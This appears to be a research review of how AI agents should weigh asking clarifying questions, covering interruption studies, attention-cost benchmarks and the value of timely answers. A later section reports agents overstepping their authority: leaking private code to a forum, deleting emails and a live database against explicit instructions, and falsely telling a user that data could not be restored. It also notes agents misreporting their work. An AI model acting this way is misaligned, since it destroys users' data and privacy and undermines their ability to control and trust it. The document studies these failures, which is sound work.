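Researchers could start by running the current models on AgentAbstain's pairs and publishing their precision as well as their pass rates on HiL-Bench. If Claude Fable 5.2 kept its high pass rate, asked few irrelevant questions and went ahead with the sound tasks, it would be hard to argue that models can't tell when to ask.

To find out which ability an agent lacks when it fails, researchers would need three versions of each task: one that is clear, one with a gap that doesn't affect the result, and one with a gap that does. They could sort the gaps using Pu and colleagues' method of deleting a detail and rerunning the task. The instructions shouldn't mention asking. When the agent asks or goes ahead, the researchers would copy the run and ask the copy whether anything is unclear and whether it matters, so that their questions couldn't influence the original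 run.

If the copies couldn't identify the gaps, the agents would be failing to notice them. If the copies found the gaps but couldn't tell the harmless ones from the serious ones, the problem would be judgement. If the copies did both but the original agents carried on without asking, current models would still have Su and Cardie's gap between knowing and showing. Better measures of doubt would do little to close that gap, so the remedy would have to come from training or from software that makes the agent ask.

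## What a question costs the user and how useful the answer is

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions has to decide whether asking about it is worth the user's trouble. The value-of-information calculation requires a number for that trouble, which developers have mostly had to make up. Experiments on people at work give some idea of how much trouble an interruption causes, though none involved an AI agent.

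### What interruptions do to people at work

The timing of an interruption affects how annoying it is. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. The researchers then interrupted 16 students during editing, video-summary and web-search tasks with a full-screen news item that the students had to match to a headline at once. Students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when the news item appeared in the middle of a step, such as while they were typing a correction, than when it appeared between steps. The timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took.

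People may work faster when someone keeps interrupting them. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German students, play a personnel manager clearing an inbox. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, participants finished the emails in 22.8 minutes in the quiet round and about 20.5 minutes in the interrupted rounds, with no more mistakes. But their average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration and effort also rose. Mark and colleagues think people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose. A developer who measured only working speed would miss the added stress, frustration and effort.

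Speed and stress did not differ significantly depending on whether the supervisor asked about personnel matters or about hot dogs for the company party. An agent's question about the user's current task may therefore be just as disruptive as one about something else.

Very short interruptions can cause mistakes. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) describes an experiment in which 300 students repeated seven steps in a fixed order, using the word "unravel" to remember the steps' initials. Every six steps or so, they had to type a few characters into a box. Typing two letters took 2.8 seconds and doubled how often students then did the wrong step. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds and tripled it. The effect appeared only on the first step after the interruption, and students who picked the right step carried it out as accurately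 as usual. Clicking "approve" takes about as long as typing two letters, so even a quick confirmation could make a user skip a step in a careful procedure.

For *Association of interruptions with increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses in Sydney hospitals as they prepared and gave 4,271 doses of medicine to 720 patients. According to Global Family Doctor's *Interruptions associated with medication errors*, the estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four, and experience gave nurses no protection against clinical errors.

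This was an observational study, so a chaotic ward might have caused both the interruptions and some of the errors. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports an experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where significantly more nurses made errors when they were interrupted. This makes it more plausible that interruptions cause errors. But they are only part of the problem, since Westbrook and colleagues found about three clinical errors for every ten doses that nurses gave without interruption.

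### A question that can wait

In the laboratory experiments, people had to respond immediately. An agent that works in the background can instead queue its questions for the user to answer between other tasks. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, conclude from earlier research that delaying interruptions until a better moment reduces the harm to speed, accuracy and mood. A queue should therefore prevent much of that harm, as long as the agent doesn't announce each new question with a pop-up.

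Software can also hold questions back more reliably than people can, because a developer can program an agent to wait. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* describes a trial in which nurses wore vests asking others to leave them alone. Interruptions affected 15.0% of observations of these nurses, compared with 20.8% in the control group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Relatives, other patients and ringing phones caused most of the interruptions.

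Even when questions wait in a queue, the user still has to read each one, remember the task and think of an answer. We can learn little about this effort from the interruption experiments, because the participants got nothing out of answering. A user whose answer has just stopped an agent from cancelling the wrong meeting may be glad it asked.

### What poor questions do to people searching the web

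Users' reactions to search systems that ask clarifying questions are more direct evidence. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product willingly answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% of them found the system helpful. Some stopped early because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. But these people had come to the system to answer questions, and someone who has handed a job to an agent in order to do something else would probably put up with fewer.

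Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. In the irreversible version of the Thursday-meeting example, a 15% error rate would cut the value of asking from 8 to 2. People presumably know their own meetings better than the details of a product, but an agent that treats every answer as certain will still ask too often.

Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, found that good questions improved users' performance and satisfaction. Poor and even middling questions did harm, so users might have been better off without them.

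In a later experiment, Zou, Sun and colleagues varied the quality of the questions over a whole search session (*Asking Clarifying Questions*). One task for their 89 participants was to plan a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. The good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. The middling one was whether the person wanted Bellevue in Nebraska, and the poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

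Poor clarifying questions lowered performance and satisfaction, and people who had just seen one explored the search results less. A good question afterwards partly offset these effects. People did even better, and finished sooner, when the system showed only the good questions.

The question about the hospital is bad because it assumes the wrong interpretation, and none of the answers offered would correct it. An agent would make the same mistake if it asked "What reason should I give the supplier?" when the user wanted to cancel the budget review. The harm could also be greater with an agent, because a person searching the web can ignore a bad question and read the results, but an agent that has stopped to wait won't continue until the user responds.

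### Charging for each question

A count of questions would treat the good and bad questions about Bellevue as equally costly. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of cost that separates them:

Attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

The sum covers every message in which the agent asks for something optional. Each message adds 1. The first bracket adds between 0 and 1 for reading effort, where r is a readability score from 0 to 20. The second adds between 0 and 1 if the question was avoidable, where v is a score from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer should be. A clear, useful question with r = 16 and v = 8 adds 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. A muddled, less useful one with r = 10 and v = 2 adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3.

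GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, assigns both scores. Its input includes the conversation up to the question but not the user's reply. It should give a high v only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. Asking for a shopper's size can meet these conditions, but asking for a price shown on the product page can't, because the agent can look it up. Exchanges that a company's rules require, such as identity checks, get a cost score of zero.

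Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, in four domains: retail, airline and telecoms customer service, and online shopping. Another model, GPT-5.5, played the customers. It opened with a vague request such as "Find me milks & creams" and revealed the dietary requirements, package size and price limit only when asked. The researchers then limited how many times an agent could ask. These are the results compared with unlimited asking:

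| Limit per task | Cut in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much performance was lost by limiting questions. With unlimited questions, agents scored an average of 49.4 out of 100 for task reward. Judging by the figures, they would have scored about 35 without asking any. With limits, they kept 86% of the total score but lost half of the improvement that came from asking questions.

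Whether agents should be allowed to ask more than three questions depends on how much users value their attention. When the limit of three was removed, the extra questions agents asked earned 1.8 points of reward per unit of cost, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of cost should prefer the limit.

Agents averaged almost four required exchanges per task, and counting each as 1 reduces the savings to 38%, 27% and 17%. Agents tended to put several questions in a message, particularly when they could send only one, but counting the questions separately makes little difference to the savings.

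Telling agents to ask sparingly worked less well than a fixed limit, cutting attention cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a value-of-information gate, meant to block questions not worth asking. Its attention cost was 30.7, slightly worse than the 29.5 for unlimited asking, and its reward was 2 points lower.

These results count against this version of the gate, but they don't refute the general approach of weighing each question's benefit against its burden on the user. The gate judged questions by information gain, not by how much an answer would improve the result. It also let confirmations and suggestions through unchecked, and in customer service it sent a question it had rejected if the agent's second rewrite failed too. Zhang and colleagues later fixed the enforcement and gave three GPT models both the gate and a limit on questions. For the same amount of user attention,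 these agents scored 4.6 points lower than agents with only the limit, so the gate was also choosing worse questions. The researchers didn't test the original method in its original setting.

Having the agent check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%, with little loss of reward. The check removed 20% of the questions with the lowest value scores but only 5% of those with the highest. It also wrongly blocked some questions. In online shopping, for example, it sometimes blocked a question about the customer's waist size because the product page listed the sizes available.

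Results varied more between models than between methods. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than 7 points of reward per unit of user attention, while none of the other six models gained more than 3.3. In telecoms, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The limit on questions should therefore vary by model. If a unit of attention is worth three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the others with one.

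Asking fewer questions wouldn't solve every problem. Shoppers had about seven hidden requirements on average, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them.

### Whether the cost measure matches what people feel

To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of questions and say which was easier to read or better justified. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices matched the annotators' 90% of the time, about as often as the annotators' choices matched each other.

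Two other annotators read 120 pairs of whole conversations, without knowing the scores, and judged which would be more tiring for the user. In half of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. The score for avoidable questions alone predicted their choices nearly as well, at 74%, while the length of the questions did little better than chance. People seem to mind avoidable questions much more than long ones, which agrees with the studies of web search.

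This supports the ranking but not the exact numbers, and a score of 2.3 can't be converted into minutes or stress. The researchers decided in advance that a completely avoidable question could add as much to the user's burden as the interruption itself, rather than deriving that weight from how people felt. The annotators were also reading about someone else's conversation, so they weren't interrupted and didn't have to find the answers.

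### Whether the answers improve the result

Even a question that takes the user little effort isn't worth asking if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. An "operator", either a person or a simulated user, knows several facts that are missing from the agent's records, and a program can calculate how much each fact is worth.

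In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40 today. Only the first change alters the best plan, although both sound equally important. To value knowing whether a fact is true, the program finds the plan that does least badly in either case and calculates how far that plan could fall short of the best one. If the same plan is best in both cases, knowing the fact has no value.

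The agent can ask questions before it submits its first plan. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. These are the results for four models with a simulated operator:

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't work | Decisive facts learned | Matching irrelevant facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
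| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

The answers were clearly useful. When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. But the models were bad at working out which facts they needed. The three that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the decisive facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones. On the larger tasks, this small gap disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions on each of these tasks and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the irrelevant ones.

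The rules made the agents' job harder than it would often be in real life. Operators could answer only questions about a specific object, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" Tang and colleagues ruled out "Any other constraints?" because one answer could have revealed everything. Yet a sensible new employee would ask a dispatcher that question, and a helpful dispatcher would mention the vehicle. The results show that agents have trouble choosing specific questions, but they probably understate what an agent could learn from a cooperative person.

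### How real people answer

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants completed 79 sessions and wrote 321 replies, which were shorter than those of an ordinary simulated user. The biggest difference came after the agent proposed a wrong plan, when 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's. In the vehicle example, a person might write "That won't work" without adding that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00.

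A user who behaves like this makes it harder for an agent to act on a guess and rely on correction, because the agent learns that it was wrong but not why, and has to guess again or ask after all. However, the participants were role-playing from notes on a screen, and might have explained more if the plan had been for their own business.

Simulated users can distort results in either direction. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of runs with the ordinary simulated user and 32.9% of runs with people. After revisions, the plan was still unworkable in 6.1% and 7.6% of runs, respectively. A benchmark with this simulated user would therefore have made the agent look much worse at asking questions than it was with people, and perhaps slightly better at recovering from a mistake.

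In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, the choice of simulated customer changed which method looked best. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, checking questions against past answers raised the reward by 11.7 points when the simulated customers revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the customers' original instructions. Zhang and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic.

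Tang and colleagues used their recordings to build a more realistic simulated operator. When it replies to a wrong plan, it leaves out the fact that would correct the plan 48% of the time. On 11 measures of how people reply, it was about half as far from the human average as the ordinary simulated user. The table of four models is based on this operator. However, it imitates only 19 people in one experiment, and customers or programmers may behave differently.

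Benchmarks with simulated users can still be informative if researchers allow for this, though comparisons are more trustworthy than absolute scores. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to ask for the facts on 24 tasks, it produced 14 unworkable first plans with one simulated operator and 16 with the other. When it had the facts from the start, it produced only one or two. The gap between these two conditions is much larger than the difference between the operators.

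Researchers should also score the first plan separately from the final one, because a rejection gives the agent a hint it didn't have to ask for. On a scale from 0 for the best plan to 1 for an unworkable one, GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections despite asking almost no questions. HiL-Bench's simulated user supplies the missing information whenever a question targets it, so agents never get misleading or incomplete answers. The newest models' high scores on HiL-Bench show that they can find the right questions, but not how well they handle the answers people give.

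### What nobody has measured yet

None of these studies measured both how much an agent's question burdened a real user and how much the answer helped that same user. The interruption experiments measured the burden of questions that were useless to the person answering. Ask2Decide measured the benefit of the facts but not the operators' time or annoyance.

A company with a popular agent could measure how much questions disrupt users and how useful the answers are. Whenever the agent was about to ask a question and a mistake would be easy to undo, the software would randomly choose one of three options: ask immediately, wait until the user finished what they were doing, or have the agent guess without asking. The company would record how long users took to answer and get back to work, and how long they later spent correcting the result. Comparing the first two groups would show how much time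 users lose when a question interrupts them. Comparing both with the third would show whether the answers saved users more time than the questions took.

The study would need to run for weeks, because people who read every question on the first day may be approving everything without reading it by day twenty. At the end of each task, the researchers could show users their earlier answers alongside the result and ask whether they would still answer the same way. That would give developers an error rate for real answers to agents' questions. They currently have to use one measured in online shoppers.

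## What a wrong guess costs

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what the user loses if the agent guesses wrong. The short rule for valuing a question treats this loss as a single number, but it can include four different costs:

- Work that someone has to redo. If the agent charts weekly figures and the user wanted monthly ones, the user loses a few minutes and the price of running the agent.
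- An unwanted result that nobody notices. An agent told to invite "the team" might leave out two people who joined last month, and they never hear about the meeting.
- Harm that nobody can undo, such as quoting a customer the wrong price in an email.
- Lost trust. The user may start checking everything the agent does, or stop giving it jobs it does well.

An easily fixed mistake can become irreversible if the user doesn't notice it. A wrong price in a draft takes seconds to correct, but the user can't take it back after sending the draft. Researchers know most about the fixable mistakes, because a test can check automatically whether an agent finished a task correctly.

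### How often agents fail when a detail is missing

The fullest figures come from LHAW, the study in which Pu and colleagues deleted details from tasks to see which ones mattered. They began with 188 long tasks that agents could complete, or at least get well into, when they had full instructions. The tasks came from three existing tests, covering the use of many online tools, office work in a simulated software company, and repairs to real programs. From these the researchers made 285 versions with something missing:

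1. A language model splits the instruction into separate pieces of information. For example, one task asks for a spreadsheet's header cells in a particular sky blue and for every value to be centred.
2. The model scores each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and for how easily an agent could work it out (guessability). A piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file that the agent has to be told scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally important input file that it could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
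3. The model deletes one or two pieces and tidies the grammar.
4. Agents try each version several times, and the researchers classify the gap as critical if they always fail, divergent if results vary, and benign if they reliably succeed.

Pu and colleagues discarded versions that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear request, even if the original gave an age range. The final set has 121 critical gaps, 94 divergent ones and 70 benign ones. The researchers chose roughly this mix, so it doesn't show how common each class is in real instructions.

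These are the average success rates for four or five models, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked:

| Tasks | Full instruction | Detail missing, no questions | Detail missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Program repair | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions recovered a little over half of the success lost with online tools, about a third in program repair and about a fifth in office work. The last two fractions are rough because the researchers made several versions of some tasks. A user who runs a task only once would see more failures than the table shows.

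The averages hide large differences between the classes. These are the results for online tools:

| Gap | Full instruction | Detail missing, no questions | Detail missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Most of the benefit of asking came from the critical gaps. With divergent gaps, being able to ask made no difference to average success in office work and lowered it by two points in program repair. An agent that asks about every gap it notices would therefore often take up the user's time without improving the result.

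Agents failed to recover some of their lost success because they didn't ask. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81% of its program-repair runs, and its success rate on critical gaps rose from 0% to 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, and its rate rose from 45% to 48%.

Vague details lowered success more than missing ones. When the researchers replaced details in the office tasks with phrases such as "a specific shade of blue", Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19% of the versions, compared with 30% when they deleted the details. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion leaves a gap it may notice. In AgentAbstain, agents also handled missing details better than ambiguous actions.

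Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, which raised its score for partial progress by 26 points. When told the user was too busy to be disturbed, it asked 124 questions, fewer than half as many, and its score rose by 17 points, about two thirds as much.

These models date from 2025, and current ones are better at finding information for themselves. That should help most with divergent gaps. A stronger model still can't look up a detail that only the user knows.

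### Software faults described too briefly

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 bug reports from real programs. A model shortened each report to a summary that left out most of the detail. Agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full report.

Agents fixed up to 74% more faults when they asked questions than when they had only the summary. At that rate, an agent that fixed 20 faults in 100 without asking would fix about 35. Stronger models made better use of the answers. With them, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many faults as it did with the full reports, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1.

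Claude Sonnet 4 partly made up for the missing details by exploring the code and trying several solutions. This was so expensive that the researchers tested the model on only 100 of the 500 summaries. Guessing can therefore cost money even when the guess is right. But being able to ask didn't shorten the work. The model averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

The summaries were probably harder to work from than real reports with missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the real ones more often include error messages, code snippets or steps to reproduce the fault, so ordinary vagueness is likely to cause smaller losses.

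Both studies compared the agents' work with a known correct answer, which users don't have. In real use, a failure like those in the tests could take ten minutes to fix or go unnoticed for a year.

### Mistakes that look like success

Mistakes that users don't notice are hard to count. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and identified misalignment by finding where programmers corrected the agent or objected. The overall rate of misalignment fell over time, but a growing share of the problems involved agents breaking constraints or reporting their own work inaccurately. This method can't detect wrong guesses that programmers missed, and they are more likely to miss one when the agent's report is inaccurate.

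Experiments can reveal some of these cases because the researchers see everything the agent does. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within the authority their users give them. The team, which is not the one that measured attention cost, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one, a user asks why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts the user's private code there, then gives the user the correct fix.

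Agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 of 6,864 runs (19.2%). The runs covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs. In 1,209 of the 1,315 runs, the agent also completed the task, so a user who checked only the result would have found nothing wrong.

Of the 1,315 runs, 481 used tasks where overstepping caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. The main damage in such cases is to the user's trust. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks which emails she could delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. The deleted emails were only promotions, but she now has reason to doubt that the agent will wait for permission next time.

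The researchers built every task around a pressure that might lead an agent to overstep, and 118 of the 286 tasks contained malicious material from a third party, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Only some of the pressures came from unclear instructions, such as a vague scope or a phrase with two meanings.

### How many of these cases a question would have prevented

Zhang and colleagues don't say how many cases asking would have prevented, but their data allow a rough estimate. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. If asking caused the whole difference and would have helped the other runs just as much, asking in every run would have prevented about 350 of the 1,315 cases, or 27%. That is a big assumption, because the tasks that prompted questions may have been those where the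 limits were easier to see.

In 1,002 of the 1,315 cases the agent never asked anything, and in another 214 it asked only after it had first overstepped. Asking a question first could therefore have prevented at most 1,216 cases, or 92%. The simulated user refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so a question about the action could have stopped nearly all of these if the agent had recognised that it needed permission and respected the answer. In the remaining 99 cases, the agent had asked at least one question beforehand and overstepped anyway.

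Real people refuse less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, depending on the permission system. At those rates, asking about all 1,216 actions would have stopped roughly 400 to 730 of them. Some participants may have approved actions without reading the prompts. Others may not have minded the actions, and it is debatable whether their approvals were mistakes.

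There is better evidence that agents overstep partly because they haven't been told their limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code did more than the user asked in 17.1% of runs without the statement and 0.0% with it. A user's answer to a clarifying question might work as well if it set the same limits, but the experiment didn't test this.

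### Two agents that ignored clear instructions

The best-known accidents with agents say less about guessing than they seem to, because the users had made their wishes clear.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on, according to Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026).

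Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and appears to have filled the agent's working memory. When that happens, the software compresses the record of the session to make room, and Yue said this was how the instruction to wait was lost (summarized in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026)). The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete.

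The other accident happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin had also told it not to proceed without human approval.

In both accidents, the user had already told the agent to check with them, so better judgement about unclear instructions wouldn't have helped. A block in the software might have prevented the accidents, and Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from those used for development. The accidents are still evidence of how harmful an unwanted action can be, because a deletion does the same damage whether the agent misread an instruction or ignored it.

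The Replit case also shows that users may not undo a reversible mistake if they don't know they can. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed it, he might have lost the records for good. Recovering the data didn't restore his trust in the tool, and he asked publicly how anyone could use one that ignored orders and deleted their database.

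A third accident looks more like a wrong guess. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The database and its backups were gone within nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to a misinterpreted routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. When asked to explain itself, the agent replied, "I guessed instead of verifying", according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, but the agent's own account is weak evidence of the cause. The cloud provider's system made the damage worse by wiping the backups along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

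### Why rare actions can carry most of the loss

Accidents like these make the news partly because they are unusual. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. But a small share of actions can still account for much of the expected loss.

Here is an illustrative calculation. Except for the 0.8%, all the numbers are invented. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 8 are irreversible, and it acts on a wrong reading 2% of the time in both groups. A reversible mistake takes 10 minutes to put right. The expected loss from the 992 reversible actions is 992 × 0.02 × 10, or about 198 minutes. The loss from the other eight depends on how bad an irreversible mistake is:

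| Cost of one irreversible mistake | Expected loss from the 8 irreversible actions | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 16 minutes | 7% |
| 1,240 minutes (about 21 hours) | 198 minutes | 50% |
| 5,000 minutes (about two working weeks) | 800 minutes | 80% |
| 50,000 minutes (about five working months) | 8,000 minutes | 98% |

If a question takes the user one minute and always gets a correct answer, asking before every irreversible action would take 8 minutes and, in the third row, save 800. Asking before every reversible action would take 992 minutes and save 198. This difference is the strongest case for an agent that usually acts on its best guess but asks before irreversible steps.

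The conclusion depends heavily on how much time people lose to a typical irreversible mistake. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most badly judged emails probably require only an apology. If so, the first row is more accurate for most users, and rework is the larger problem. A few disasters could still raise the average a lot. If one mistake takes 50,000 minutes to deal with and 99 others take 100 minutes each, the average is about 600 minutes.

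The 0.8% is also a share of individual actions, and one task can involve hundreds. A task with 200 actions would have about an 80% chance of including at least one irreversible action if those actions were spread evenly, but they almost certainly aren't, and Anthropic couldn't link actions into whole tasks to check. Some of the actions it counted were probably tests with no real consequences, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

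### What data would settle the size of the problem

Incident databases can't show how common severe mistakes are, because they record accidents but not how many tasks went well. A company that runs a popular agent could find out by sampling whole tasks in which the agent filled a gap without asking. The company would show users each guess and ask whether the guess was right, whether they had already noticed any mistake, and how long the mistake took to fix. The answers would measure both rework and unnoticed errors.

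The sample would need to include extra tasks with irreversible actions. At the rates in the illustration, an agent makes an irreversible mistake about once in 6,250 actions, so a random sample of a million actions would contain only about 160. That is too few to estimate an average that depends on the worst one or two mistakes. Insurers' claims records would be a better source for the largest losses if insurers separated misread instructions from ignored ones.

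The company could measure trust by comparing what users delegate in the month after a wrong guess with what similar users delegate after a correct one. Researchers could also test how many cases of overstepping a question would prevent. They could restart Zhang and colleagues' 1,216 runs just before the first unauthorised action, make the agent ask a real person about it, and count the runs in which the agent still went ahead.

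## At what point in a task a question still helps

An agent with a question worth asking still has to choose when to ask it. The short rule for valuing a question compares asking now with never asking, but an agent can also investigate first, or do some of the work, and ask later. An agent that asks too early may ask for something it would have found in the next file it opened, while waiting too long may mean it has already built on a wrong guess.

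Pu and colleagues define two timing errors. An agent asks too late if the answer would have been useful earlier in the run. It asks too early if it asks three or more questions, all in the first tenth of the run, without exploring anything in between. Suppose a user wants a monthly sales report. The agent asks too late if it fills in every table before asking which currency to use. It asks too early if it asks about currency, layout and date format before opening last month's report, which would have answered all three questions.

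### Supplying the missing detail at different moments

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as the work goes on. The researchers ran 84 of the task versions that Pu and colleagues had made by deleting details, more than 6,000 runs in all. Three models worked on all the tasks, and a fourth only on those with online tools.

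The researchers didn't let the agents ask questions, but sent them the missing detail at a set moment, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They first measured how many actions each model took on a task with the full instruction, then sent the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. This let them measure how much an answer helps, regardless of whether the agent would have noticed that it needed one.

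They expected the value to shrink according to this bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VoI(0) is the value of having the missing detail from the start, and VoI(t) is the value of getting it at time t. C(t), the commitment, is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on that detail. Suppose knowing the goal from the start raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. If half of the agent's actions so far depended on its guess about the goal, learning the goal now can add at most 20 of those 40 percentage points. Gulati and colleagues predicted that information about the goal would lose value fastest, because nearly every step depends on it, while a file's location affects only the steps that use the file.

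The bound assumes that the agent can't undo its work. An agent can't unsend an email, but it can usually rebuild a table that has the wrong columns. The formula also includes only the actions taken so far. If the first of an agent's 20 actions depended on a wrong guess, C is 1 and the formula gives the answer no value, even though 19 actions remain. The formula explains why late answers tend to lose value, but it isn't a reliable limit.

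These are the shares of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. Each case is one model working on one task:

| Missing detail | Full instruction | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools: goal (18 cases) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Online tools: input (28) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
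| Program repair: goal (21) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Program repair: input (24) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Program repair: constraint (31) | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

In tasks that used online tools, clarifying a missing goal lost most of its value early. One task asked for data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet. Agents that learned 10% of the way through that the user wanted CSV produced it from the start. By the halfway point, two of three models had committed to a different format and had to discard three to five actions.

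Success fell more slowly when the missing detail was an input rather than a goal, from 0.46 to 0.36 by the halfway point, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents can wait longer to ask about inputs. But inputs also raised success less to begin with, and by the 30% point both kinds of detail had lost about three quarters of the gain they gave at 10%. In program repair, inputs lost their value faster than goals. A goal supplied at the 90% point kept over half of its early gain, while an input kept about a third. The evidence that goals are more urgent than inputs therefore comes from one set of tasks.

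### Whether a late answer is worse than none

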